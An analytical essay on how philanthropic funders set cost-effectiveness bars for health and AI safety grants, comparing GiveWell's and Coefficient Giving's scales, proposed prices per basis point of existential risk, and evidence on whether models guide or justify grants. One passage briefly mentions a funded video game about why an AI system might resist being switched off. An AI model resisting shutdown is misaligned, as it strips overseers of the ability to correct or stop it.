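Elections affect the last row most. If a law has a 10% chance of repeal each year, a nine-year speed-up is worth only about six years of benefit. Elections can also delay a program that nobody opposes, as a presidential election in Kenya did with the malaria vaccine.

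Dividing credit among funders is a problem even when a law lasts. Suppose three groups campaign for a bill that would fail without any one of them. Each group's funder can truthfully say the law depended on its grant, but if all three count the whole benefit, they count it three times. If any one group's campaign would have been enough, each funder finds that its own grant made no difference, even though the bill would have failed without all three grants.

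*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) discusses a remedy from game theory called the Shapley value. It averages what a group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined, and gives each group a third of the credit in both cases. But the calculation requires knowing what every possible combination of groups would have achieved. There are eight combinations for three groups and 1,024 for ten. Côté and Steuwer conclude that nobody has this information for aid programs. A one-third share of the credit is also no reason for a donor to fund a group if the other two will win without it.

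Côté and Steuwer mainly object that charity evaluators assume a little more money does a little more good, whereas laws and social norms tend to change all at once. Neyman's model addresses this for elections by estimating the chance that one more vote decides the race. If a candidate has a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, each extra vote has about a 1 in 62,500 chance of changing the result. This estimate is possible because past primaries show how wide the margins tend to be, but AI bills have no comparable record.

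### When a rough number is enough

Such grants may still be worth modeling because the possible gains are very large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was justified in most of the scenarios he modeled, without counting future generations. For health programs, GiveWell argues that raising a government's coverage by a few percentage points can reach millions of people, and that GiveWell would miss some of its best options if it funded only what it can measure well.

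With stakes this high, an estimate can be far off without changing the decision. Even counting only people alive now, Bores's election would have to lower existential risk by only about 0.002 basis points to do as much good as $8.5 million spent on bed nets. Neyman's estimate is more than 900 times that, and the version with lower percentages is almost 50 times that.

However, this test is too easy, because almost any plan to influence a large budget or a dangerous technology would pass it. GiveWell defended a $6 million grant for health advisers to governments partly by noting that the advisers would only have to make a few million dollars of public spending 20% to 30% more cost-effective. *Technical Support Units*, a critique of that grant, replied that work at this level always offers an "enticing carrot" of huge potential.

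Comparing policy bets with one another is more demanding, but a rough model can rule some out. Neyman judged that donations to other promising candidates were two to ten times less cost-effective than donations to Bores. Spending $8.5 million on training would produce about ten careers in AI governance, and Neyman thought these were probably worth less than the seat too. Under the same model, some people should not donate. Donations are public, and a policy researcher who hoped to work for the federal government could lose more influence by being turned down for a job than a small donation would add.

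A grant can look cost-effective by a wide margin and still do harm. GiveWell calculated that a 1% fall in farm revenue in India would cancel the benefit of cutting the country's pesticide suicides by 60%. Studies in Sri Lanka and South Korea found no sign that pesticide bans had reduced harvests, but they could not rule out an effect that small, so GiveWell lowered its estimate by 30%.

A model of an AI campaign can include the same kind of check. Critics of ControlAI feared that warning governments about AI risk could start an arms race, just as worry about that risk had helped bring about companies such as OpenAI. ControlAI replied that decisions in democracies involve many people, which favors caution. If a ban would remove 5 percentage points of risk and an arms race would add 5, the campaign does net harm if it is more likely to start the race than to win the ban.

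## How funders set the bar a grant must clear

Funders compare a grant's estimated cost-effectiveness with a bar, which represents the cost-effectiveness of the next best use of the money. A grant estimated at 10x is a good choice if the best alternative is 5x, but a mistake if the same money could pay for a program at 15x.

Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain where a bar comes from with two imaginary malaria charities. They worked at Open Philanthropy and use its scale for health grants, which differs from GiveWell's. One charity hands out nets. Its first $10 million is worth 1,100x and its second 1,000x, because the extra money lets it expand into an area with slightly less malaria. The other looks for new treatments. Its first $10 million is worth 2,000x but its second only 500x, because it may not find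 enough specialists to hire.

| Budget | What the last $10 million pays for | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | First grant for research | 2,000x |
| $20 million | First grant for nets | 1,100x |
| $30 million | Second grant for nets | 1,000x |
| $40 million | Second grant for research | 500x |

The second grant for nets is worth 1,000x in every row, but a funder with $20 million should turn it down, while one with $30 million should make it. A larger budget lowers the bar because funders make the best grants first. If a funder gave all of a $20 million budget to the research charity because it had the highest estimate, the grants would average 1,250x, compared with 1,550x for one grant to each charity.

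A change in the bar affects some programs much more than others. If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, the net charity loses half its money and the research charity loses nothing. In 2021, Open Philanthropy assumed that doubling total funding for programs like GiveWell's lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%. For research and advocacy, it expected returns closer to logarithmic, under which doubling the funding halves the value of the next dollar. Under these assumptions, a funder that halves its bar should spend about six times as much on programs like GiveWell's but only twice as much on research and advocacy.

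### The last dollar

Most large funders spend their money over decades, so the next best use of a dollar may be far in the future. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described its approach in a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If each dollar does less good than the one before, spending an extra dollar today means giving up the last and least valuable dollar the funder would ever have spent. The funder should therefore make every grant that does more good per dollar than that last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

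Berger and Favaloro describe how a funder with perfect information would set the bar. The funder lists every grant it could make over the next 50 years, ranks them by cost-effectiveness, and sets aside money for each, starting at the top, until the money runs out. The cost-effectiveness of the last grant funded is the bar for the whole period. Later grants need less money now, because savings earn a return. At 7% a year, about $935,000 today pays for a $1 million grant next year.

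Nobody can write such a list, so Open Philanthropy simulated one. Investment returns are a reason to wait, but the world is getting richer and other donors keep taking the best opportunities, which are reasons to give now. Berger and Favaloro report that the best balance was to spend roughly 8% to 10% a year of the remaining assets meant for programs like GiveWell's. In the 2021 version of the model, the bar fell by about 4% a year. The real bar has moved much more, mostly because Open Philanthropy kept revising its forecast of how much money would be available.

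### Two scales for health

GiveWell states its bar as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to very poor people. It picks a level at which it expects to have enough money for every program it finds above the bar. In 2022, for example, it thought it could find up to $750 million in grants at 6x or better but expected to receive only $500 million to $600 million, so a bar of 6x would have been too low (GiveWell 2022).

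By May 2026, GiveWell expected enough new funding to lower its bar from 8x to 6x, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). A program at 6x with the same mix of benefits as nets in Uganda would avert a death for about $13,000. GiveWell estimates that the lower bar may add $90 million in grants this year, a small part of the growth in its grants from $418 million in 2025 to perhaps $1 billion in 2026. It is also finding more programs that would have cleared the old bar, because its research team has doubled in two years to 79 people and it is looking for larger grants.

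On Coefficient Giving's scale, a grant at 1x does as much good per dollar as giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Like GiveWell's, the scale is logarithmic in income, so $1 is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500. This puts cash for very poor people at roughly 100x. The foundation values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a program that buys one for $100 is at 1,000x, and a program that buys one for $50 is at 2,000x.

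| Date | Coefficient Giving's health bar | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100x | Cash transfers could absorb very large sums |
| 2019 | About 1,000x | GiveWell had found unfunded programs 5 to 15 times as good as cash |
| November 2021 | About 1,000x | Assets had grown, but health now counted for more |
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | Available assets had fallen by about 40% |
| 2023 | Just over 2,000x | Lower assets, more money reserved for catastrophic risks, better health grants to choose from |
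| December 2025 | About 2,000x | Assets had risen by half, but so had the supply of good grants |
| July 2026 | About 1,000x | Much more funding expected in future |

The two 1,000x entries before 2022 represent different costs per healthy year. In 2019 Open Philanthropy valued a healthy year at $50,000, so a health program had to deliver one for $50. It doubled that value in 2021, which raised the cost allowed under the bar to $100. It also warned that it wasn't confident that its bar, or the rough calculations it compared with the bar, were correct to within a factor of two. Every change since then has been by about a factor of two or less.

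Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the latest cut to the bar. The foundation expects its main funder, Good Ventures, and other donors to give much more in the coming years. Its last dollar will then do less good, so more of today's grants clear the bar. It also thinks that advanced AI, if all goes well, could make the world so much richer that health charity is needed less, which is another reason to spend sooner. The funding forecast could easily be wrong, because much of the expected money depends on the value of "extremely volatile assets".

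### Converting one scale into the other

Coefficient Giving now equates 1,000x on its own scale with about 4.5x on GiveWell's, so 1x on GiveWell's scale equals about 222x on Coefficient Giving's. Cash transfers are the benchmark (1x) on GiveWell's scale and about 100x on Coefficient Giving's, so a conversion based on cash alone would be about 100 to 1. Two adjustments explain most of the difference.

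One of them allows for the two organizations' habits as modelers. In their comparisons of each other's grants, Coefficient Giving's figures were about 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants and, for its own, 1.27 times in 2022 and about three times in 2025. The foundation gave equal weight to both groups of researchers and combined the two gaps into one "fudge factor", which was 1.18 in 2022 and 1.6 in 2025. It doesn't explain how it combined them, but averaging the reciprocals gives both published numbers:

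2 ÷ (1 ÷ 1.11 + 1 ÷ 1.27) ≈ 1.18

2 ÷ (1 ÷ 1.11 + 1 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.6

The other adjustment reflects values. Coefficient Giving gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, so GiveWell's programs look better on its scale if more of their benefit comes from health. It had assumed that health made up 50% of the benefit and raised this to 77% after reviewing a sample of grants. Together the two revisions made GiveWell's programs look 44% better:

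(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 0.50) ≈ 1.44

The conversion matters because Coefficient Giving wants its bar and GiveWell's to be equal. If GiveWell's weakest grant is at 6x and Coefficient Giving's is at the equivalent of 4.5x, moving $1 from the second to the first does a third more good, and moving more money keeps helping until the bars are equal. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion mainly for this reason. If GiveWell's bar still stays higher, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or giving GiveWell more.

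With the conversion Coefficient Giving used before 2025, 1,000x would have equaled about 6.5x. Its own grants would then have had the slightly higher bar, and the argument would have favored them over GiveWell. An ordinary average of the two gaps would instead have given a fudge factor of about 2 and put the foundation's bar at only 3.5x. Where several hundred million dollars go therefore depends partly on how the foundation averages two numbers, one of which it knows only as "roughly 3x". But it had other reasons to give more to GiveWell, including GiveWell's ability to spend large sums quickly on delivering health programs.

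GiveWell's bar also decides more of its grants than Open Philanthropy's does. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, describe GiveWell as close to the ideal of ranking all grant opportunities in one list and funding them from the top. Open Philanthropy instead gave each program a budget for several years and left many choices to the staff who ran it. About 75% of its planned health spending for 2024, excluding money for GiveWell's recommendations, came from these earlier commitments. Berger and Oehlsen expected the bar to matter most in decisions about whether to start new programs, and some individual grants to fall below it.

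### Cotra's floor for existential risk

None of these bars apply to AI safety. Open Philanthropy kept the far future and farm animals out of its health framework and divided its budget among several worldviews, each based on a different view of what matters most. Cotra tried to estimate what the last dollar would be worth under a worldview focused mainly on the long-term future.

She was looking for a program that, like cash transfers, was large enough to absorb all the money without its returns falling much. AI safety was too small a field. Biology is expensive and already employs many people who could do useful work, so she chose research to speed up the response to new diseases. The money would pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, quick tests to identify a new virus on the spot, and faster ways to find drugs. The aim was to have the first doses of a vaccine or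 antiviral within a few weeks of a virus appearing, instead of many months.

Cotra assumed that the world would get this technology eventually, so the benefit was a speed-up, as in the models of policy grants. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, it would remove part of one year's existential risk from disease. She didn't give her inputs in the interview, but these illustrative ones lead to her result. Suppose $10 billion brings the technology forward by a year, the risk in that year is 1 in 10,000, and the technology would remove half of it:

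$10 billion ÷ (1/10,000 × 50%) = $200 trillion per world saved

Cotra thought $200 trillion per world saved was a good price, since it is less than two years of the world's economic output. A world saved is 10,000 basis points, so this equals $20 billion per basis point, or 0.05 basis points per $1 billion. It is also $25,000 for each of the 8 billion people alive today.

That is about five times what GiveWell estimates it costs to avert a death with bed nets. If the average person has 32.5 years left, it comes to about $770 per year of life, or 130x on Coefficient Giving's health scale. If we count only people alive now, Cotra's program is hardly better than the cash transfers she took as her model and far below a bar of 1,000x, so its appeal depends on counting future generations.

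Cotra meant the figure to be conservative. The foundation would probably spread its money over several causes, and it thought work on AI was more cost-effective than this. She wanted to check that a very large budget for the long-term future could buy something worthwhile. The answer didn't change how fast the foundation spent, because its problem at the time was finding enough people to fund. She had started on another estimate, a best guess instead of a lower bound, which divided the money among ten programs and focused on AI.

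A floor is of limited use to a grantmaker. It justifies rejecting a grant that removes less than 0.05 basis points per $1 billion, but a grant that removes 0.5 might still be worse than the true last dollar.

### Bars that differ 200-fold

Linchuan Zhang made that objection in the comments on his own EA Forum question. Zhang (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off*, asked how much the effective altruism movement should be willing to pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. The table compares Cotra's figure with five bars that other people gave, most of them in reply to Zhang.

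| Source of the bar | Price of one basis point | Basis points per $1 billion | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | $20 billion | 0.05 | Faster response to new diseases |
| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion | 1 | "Very rough gut estimate" |
| Anonymous | $100 million to $10 billion | 1 | A range, with its geometric mean |
| Zhang | $300 million | 3.3 | Recent funding decisions, for urgent grants |
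| Simon Skade | $154 million | 6.5 | Risk added if the movement lost $2 billion |
| William Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | 10 | Another person's view of one fund |

The highest is 200 times the lowest, and Zach Stein-Perlman's answer widens the spread further. He first thought of $50 million to $100 million per basis point, but decided he would not take $100 million from existing work in exchange for one basis point. He settled on about $50 million, or 20 basis points per $1 billion.

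Kiely called his method wrong. He started from someone else's opinion that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund did 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health, and multiplied $4,250 per life by 800,000 lives. Skade assumed a total of $50 billion and guessed that losing $2 billion of it would raise the risk over the next century from 10% to 10.13%. Zhang worked backward from one project that people had recently become willing to fund. He wrote in 2022 that a higher price was more likely to be right than a lower one, and worried that others would build on his numbers. At least one person did, in an unpublished set of estimates described in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026).

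Part of the spread arises because some people estimate what a basis point is worth and others estimate what a donor should pay for it. Sempere compares the confusion to buying headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 to someone who works better with them, but nobody should pay that much when an excellent pair costs under $500. Similarly, preventing extinction may be worth an enormous sum, but a donor with a limited budget should look for the cheapest basis points available. SoGive calculates that if value alone set the price, at £5,000 per life, a basis point would cost £4 billion counting only present people and up to £2.5 × 10⁵⁵, more money than exists, counting a vast future.

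Sempere, who wrote the analysis for SoGive some years before publishing it, derived limits from budgets instead. For the lower limit, Sempere assumed that donors who care about existential risk could remove all of it with the money they have. They would then pay about $5.4 million per basis point, so they should eagerly fund any opportunity at that price. For the upper limit, Sempere imagined a project that employs tens of millions of people for many years and removes a 100% risk. That comes to roughly $3 billion per basis point, and Sempere saw a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency. The two limits differ by a factor of more than 500. The upper limit can rule out a very bad grant, and it rules out Cotra's program, which costs almost seven times as much per basis point. The other bars in the table lie between the two limits, except for the top of the anonymous range.

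### What $1 billion a year does to the last dollar

No funder appears to publish a bar like this for AI work now. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions grants "clearly above our bar" but doesn't state what that bar is. It does report that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

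Sixfold growth should have made the last dollar less valuable, and the curves that Open Philanthropy used for health give an estimate of the drop. With logarithmic returns, the last dollar would now do a sixth as much good as in 2024. With the flatter curve for GiveWell's programs, it would do about half as much. If the last dollar in 2024 removed risk at a rate of 2.2 basis points per $1 billion, the median of the six bars in the table, the rate would now be about 0.4 on the logarithmic curve and 1.1 on the flatter one.

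AI spending can be compared with health grants by counting only the benefit to people alive today. Removing one basis point of risk is worth about 26 million years of life to them, or $2.6 billion at the foundation's new health bar of $100 per year. AI spending therefore meets that bar if $1 billion removes 0.38 basis points. Before July, the bar was twice as high and $1 billion had to remove 0.77. On the steeper curve, the last dollar spent on AI would now do about as much for present people as the last dollar spent on health, and on the flatter curve it would do about three times as much. But both results are proportional to the starting figure of 2.2, which is the median of a few guesses.

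The curves also assume a fixed supply of projects, but the field has grown, and Coefficient Giving now helps start organizations it thinks should exist. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new group led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. More projects would keep the value of the last dollar up. However, some of the new money pays for higher salaries and more computing power at existing groups, so research may grow more slowly than spending.

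Money may not be the main limit on the foundation's grantmaking, because the foundation describes staff time as its main constraint and expects to keep turning down good proposals. A funder short of staff time can't evaluate every grant that would be more cost-effective than the last dollar it will ever spend, so even the weakest grant it makes may be much more cost-effective than that dollar. Such a funder also has a reason to prefer large grants, which move more money per hour of work. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

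Cotra's rule allows for this kind of surge. She expected the best opportunities in AI safety to come roughly five to ten years before AI transforms the world, when funders can see more clearly what is needed but other donors' money hasn't yet arrived. Coefficient Giving now thinks that transformation could come within a few years and that many new donors may be on the way. Both beliefs lower the value of a dollar saved for later, and so lower the bar for spending it now. If they are wrong, the foundation will have spent money on weak grants that it could have saved for better ones.

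## Do the models guide grants or justify them?

A funder who already likes a grant can build a model that supports it, and the finished spreadsheet will look much like one that guided the decision. The difference is whether the funder would have refused the grant if the model had given a different result. If the funder would have made the grant anyway, the model only justified it.

Outsiders can't observe what a funder would have done without its estimates, but they can look for signs that the estimates guide its grants. For example, the funder may have set its cost-effectiveness bar before making an estimate, or refused grants its staff liked because the estimates were too low. If a funder's estimates have never stopped a grant, it probably isn't using them to choose. Other signs are that a result overturned a ranking the funder used to believe, that the funder published how much each input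 could change before the decision would change, or that it later compared its estimates with what happened.

### How far GiveWell follows its numbers

GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness analyses "the single most important input" into its recommendations. Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, has said they account for 80% or more of the decision, though GiveWell has no official figure. The analyses used to count for less. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky wrote that the analyses of top charities had probably helped more by making the staff clarify and debate their views than by showing which charities were better.

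The best sign that the numbers now matter is that moving the bar changes which programs GiveWell funds. Before GiveWell lowered its bar from 8x to 6x in May 2026, it would probably have refused a program estimated at 7x. Afterwards it would probably have funded the same program, even though nothing about the program had changed. GiveWell has also used its estimates to drop charities early, typically when a charity seems unlikely to be at least two to three times as cost-effective as cash.

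Cost-effectiveness estimates have less influence on decisions about programs close to the funding bar. GiveWell may fund a program slightly below the bar if it seems especially strong in ways the model leaves out, and may turn down one slightly above it. A small share of its grants rely on qualitative reasoning instead of substantial modeling. Its two examples are a grant for research on the spillovers of cash transfers and one to the Agency Fund, where the investigator thought the expected benefit justified the cost but may not have done a formal analysis. GiveWell gives no example of a grant that staff wanted to make but rejected because of a model's result, which would be the most convincing evidence that the models guide its grants.

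In at least one case, the model could not have guided the grants it evaluated. GiveWell estimated what its support for India's deworming days had achieved only after it had made the grants, though the estimate can inform future ones.

Giving What We Can's outside review, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), describes GiveWell's work as "remarkably evenhanded" and reports no impression of exaggeration. The reviewers did note how much the work depends on judgment, including for some key deworming inputs. GiveWell's staff have a lot of discretion over those inputs. For example, lowering the replicability adjustment from 13% to 5% would have put every deworming charity below the 2022 bar, and few outsiders could have said which number was wrong.

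### What Coefficient Giving shows of its AI grants

For health grants, Coefficient Giving publishes examples that anyone can test. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a $350,000 grant to a team developing a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. For the scanner to have a sizable effect, regulators must validate it, and regulators in countries where lead paint is a serious risk must use it and then get lead out of the paint on sale. The foundation multiplied its best guesses for these steps and expected the project to remove 0.16% of the world's lead burden, saving about 23,000 years of healthy life. That put the grant at roughly 6,500x on the foundation's scale, above its bar of 2,000x at the time.

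A reader can work out what would have changed the decision. If each of the three steps were a third less likely, the estimate would drop to about 1,950x, just below the bar for the grant.

The foundation says its methods are most developed for health, and that it may skip a full analysis when a grant is very small or hard to model. AI safety grants are often hard to model. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, written before the foundation changed its name, describes a separate system for grants on catastrophic risks. Staff put each grant they recommend into one of five tiers, from tier 1, the best, to tier 5, the lowest they are open to funding. A grant's tier could determine whether it goes ahead, and staff may well do a calculation before choosing the tier. But the definition doesn't state how much risk a tier 3 grant should remove, so outsiders have no figure to check.

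In 2021 an Open Philanthropy employee wrote that the staff still did "lots" of cost-effectiveness calculations internally. Every AI project they had examined from a longtermist point of view, the employee added, had looked nearly as likely to do harm as good, so they had worked almost entirely on building knowledge and bringing in talented people. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), Luke Muehlhauser similarly wrote that most of the foundation's AI funding had gone to developing talent and to basic research, rather than to groups that advocate specific measures, because the foundation was so unsure how large the risk was and what would reduce it.

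This is the best public evidence that analysis changed what the foundation funded in AI. But the foundation's choice depended mostly on whether a project would help or harm, and little on a precise estimate of benefit per dollar. The conclusion is also open to question, because if nobody can tell whether direct work on AI helps, training more people to do it is a good idea only if they will know better later.

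Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that it had since shortened its investigations, and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The announcement explains this grant and several larger ones without estimating how much risk they remove.

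Twelve days is plenty of time for a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so speed alone doesn't show that nobody did one. But a fast decision leaves less time, and fewer people, to challenge the inputs. If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, as the foundation believes, waiting for a better estimate also has a downside.

A calculation would help only if the foundation had chosen a threshold beforehand. At the prices per basis point that people have proposed, a $10 million grant would have to reduce existential risk by at least 0.0005 to 0.1 basis points, depending on the price. An estimate of 0.01 basis points meets the lowest of these thresholds but not the highest, so a funder who chooses the threshold afterwards can approve or refuse the grant as it likes.

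### A refusal without a number

In May 2026 a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explained why groups that the foundation rates highly may still be short of money. One reason was that extra funding would do some good but not enough to clear the foundation's bar. Others were that the foundation lacked the staff time to investigate, or that the group wanted a wider range of donors. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons applies to a given group.

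The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, published the rejection letters it received from funders. Open Philanthropy wrote that the center's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for advocacy groups of its legal type, and expressed doubts about its political skills, but gave no scores or estimates. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote that it had found more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The center's director wanted to know how many bills the center should have helped to edit, and how many meetings with officials it should have held, for $2 million.

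The director had spent five years running competitions for grants to homelessness services, where applicants could see the scoring rules in advance. A rehousing program earned up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to 3 for getting its clients health insurance. Rules like these commit the funder before it sees who has applied, though they are not a cost-effectiveness model. The director proposed similar rules for AI grants and would let funders override the score if they explained why in writing.

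One grantmaker objected that applicants would chase the points, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The director answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. A more serious problem is that even a good meeting in Congress is only indirectly related to lowering the chance of catastrophe, whereas housing someone comes close to meeting the goal of a homelessness program. Published scores would make refusals easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. The director had an obvious interest in the matter, but the letters support the complaint that nobody could tell from them what result would have led to a grant.

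### Outside reviews of two funds

A Longview staff member has said that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, with a method somewhat different from GiveWell's. Longview promises donors on its website that it will provide quantitative predictions of the main outcomes of each grant it recommends. Making predictions before a grant is a good sign, because someone can later compare them with the results.

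In *Evaluation report*, written for Giving What We Can, Townsend (2023) reviewed a Longview fund and found its process solid. He saw some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations and had limited information on the rest. He saw only one case in which Longview considered a grant thoroughly and then didn't fund it, so he could learn very little about whether its estimates ever lead it to reject a grant. He disclosed that Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest, because it had started the fund and written its public reports.

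At the Long-Term Future Fund, one fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is high enough. The threshold was usually between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. But the scores are overall judgments and don't come from a model, so someone who disagrees with a score can't trace it to a specific input.

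In July 2022, for example, the fund gave $100,000 to a small company for a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic could find no trace of the game. The fund manager who had evaluated the application replied that money had been unusually plentiful at the time, that most early-stage projects fail, and that he probably wouldn't make the grant again. He also asked donors not to expect analysis like GiveWell's from anyone who funds work on the long-term future, because "such analysis does not exist".

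Two of the fund's managers then disagreed about whether such games were worth funding at all. An earlier game, about an AI that makes paperclips, had drawn 450,000 players in 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into safety research because of it and thought its lasting effect was close to zero. The other knew several people who had picked up ideas about AI safety from it, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. They agreed on how popular the game had been but not on how to measure its success, so its record couldn't settle the argument.

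There is also little follow-up on grants. A critic found in 2022 that EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, had received about $50 million and made hundreds of grants but had never published an assessment of how they turned out. Another reader pointed to an outside review of about two dozen of the fund's grants.

Giving What We Can recommended both funds in 2023, although it thought the Long-Term Future Fund should record its reasoning better. It found no justifiable reason to prefer one to the other, so it divided the money equally, which was sensible without a usable comparison. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) lists new reviews of the two funds among Giving What We Can's next priorities, because it last examined them in 2023.

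### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Someone on the EA Forum asked for public estimates of how much $10 million given to a particular AI safety group would lower the risk of extinction. The first person to reply wrote that there is no GiveWell for AI safety. They said that anyone could make a rough estimate, but it would depend on invented values for the most uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree about those values, and changing them would greatly change the result. The replier still thought that people should make more such estimates.

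Another commenter agreed that the project was "doomed" in that form. This person thought the closest thing that might work was to state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. Donors who disagree about the size of the future or the chance of a catastrophe could then use the estimate that fits their beliefs.

Other replies were about incentives. Austin Chen of Manifund pointed out that large funders will get their money whether or not they publish their analyses, and that publishing exposes them to criticism. In a field where most people know one another, opinions also travel by word of mouth, and publishing a bad review of a colleague takes a thick skin. An Open Philanthropy employee who had worked at GiveWell thought estimates would go out of date too quickly. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication,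 while a line of AI research can go in and out of fashion within a few years.

The Center for AI Safety meant the models behind its quality-adjusted research years to support its decisions rather than determine them, and called the models a starting point for discussion. It also expected that few groups in the field used explicit models.

In *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, Nottingham (2025) spent about 20 hours trying to compare the cost-effectiveness of donations to AI safety nonprofits. There were more than 50 groups, too many to assess, so Nottingham first sorted them by their aims. "Guarding" groups develop checks, such as audits and regulation, that an AI system must pass before a company builds or releases it. "Robustness" groups develop the techniques that would let a system pass those checks or operate safely without them.

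Nottingham then listed 13 nonprofits whose robustness work might apply to AI far more capable than people. Six were publicly asking for donations, and Nottingham was "pretty unsure" how to rank them. The project ended with a typology but no estimates.

The typology shows why a ranking was not possible. Someone who expects regulation to make AI companies do the technical work themselves should favor guarding, while someone who expects regulation to fail should favor robustness. More hours studying the six groups would not settle which expectation is right. But 20 hours is a weak test of whether a ranking can be made, and Nottingham expected that a hundred would have led to quite different conclusions.

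The attempt also revealed a problem for small donors, who can't easily tell why a large funder has passed over a group. They worry that the funder knew something bad about the group, but it may simply not have acted yet. Manifund donors, for example, backed the research group Timaeus several months before Open Philanthropy did. Publishing reasons for refusals would help donors tell the difference.

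### Errors in a favorable direction

Karnofsky conceded in 2014 that many of the most important inputs in such calculations are guesses, and that "it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion one wishes". This can happen without dishonesty. In a 2021 essay on motivated reasoning (the habit of looking harder for reasons to believe what one would like to be true), Linchuan Zhang retold the story of a consultant who had modeled the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device for its manufacturer. The company never pressed for a particular answer, but when the consultant reread the paper about ten years later, almost every choice turned out to have slightly favored the device. Reviewers had missed this because each choice was reasonable on its own.

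Small biases in a model's inputs multiply when they all favor the same conclusion. If a model multiplies ten inputs and each is 15% too favorable, the result is about four times too high. In a model of AI risk, it is easy to defend any one input that is too favorable by a factor of two, but six such inputs make the result 64 times too high.

Zhang thought that selection makes this worse, because most people who estimate the value of AI safety work chose to work on AI safety, just as most people who start cryptocurrency companies expect prices to rise. Their models can therefore share a bias even if each author is careful. He also thought that motivated reasoning was likely in effective altruism, since its members have strong prior convictions, seldom learn whether they were right, and mostly talk to one another.

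If he was right, closer examination should usually lower an estimate. Zhang found several examples. Ajeya Cotra followed up some of the career changes that the advice group 80,000 Hours counted among its biggest successes, and several people said the group had played a smaller part than it claimed. Giving What We Can, estimating its own impact in 2015, discounted future donations at 3.5% a year when other groups in the movement were using 10% to 20%. A donation of $100 made in 20 years counts as $50 today at 3.5%, but only $15 at 10%. Zhang also cited Sempere's less favorable result for resilient foods, though Sempere commented that the group behind the original model was not uniquely bad, only "uniquely transparent".

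But the optimizer's curse would produce the same pattern. People tend to recheck the estimates that attracted attention, and those are disproportionately the ones that were too high by luck. Separating the two explanations would require redoing a random sample of estimates, including those for unfunded projects. If the estimates in that sample also proved too high, luck in the selection could not explain it. Zhang argued only that the evidence was consistent with widespread bias.

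He also noted that internal analyses almost never conclude that an organization's own work isn't worth the money. Readers replied with counterexamples, including the Open Philanthropy employee's finding that AI projects were nearly as likely to do harm as good. Another reader said the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had dropped much of its early curriculum after deciding it was achieving little. The staff based that decision mainly on their impressions, not on a model.

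A year later, Zhang judged that the essay had probably not been worth the time spent writing and reading it, because he knew of no important decision it had improved. He also accepted the criticism that he had treated the movement as one body, when a small number of people make most of the important funding decisions and he had examined few of those decisions.

### What written inputs make possible

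Zhang wanted people to keep using models. Dropping the numbers leaves the bias in place and makes it harder to find, because a reader can't check a conclusion that rests on "good judgment". The consultant could find the bias in the old paper only because the paper recorded each choice.

Publishing a model's inputs also lets readers correct them. One person on the EA Forum modeled the value of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare. Someone who knew about the project replied that it had cost about $30,000, a tenth of the figure used in the estimate. If the other inputs stay the same, that correction makes the project ten times as cost-effective.

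This mistake had made the project look worse, as had the faulty viewing figures for AI safety videos and the mistaken 0.75% in Hazem's career calculator. These errors are only weak evidence against Zhang's prediction that errors would make projects look better, because people are quicker to report a mistake that hurts them than one that helps. The creators of the videos, for example, corrected their own figures. An evaluator who relies on volunteers to find errors will end up with estimates that are too high, even if the original mistakes were equally common in both directions. Paying someone with no stake in the result to check every input would avoid this.

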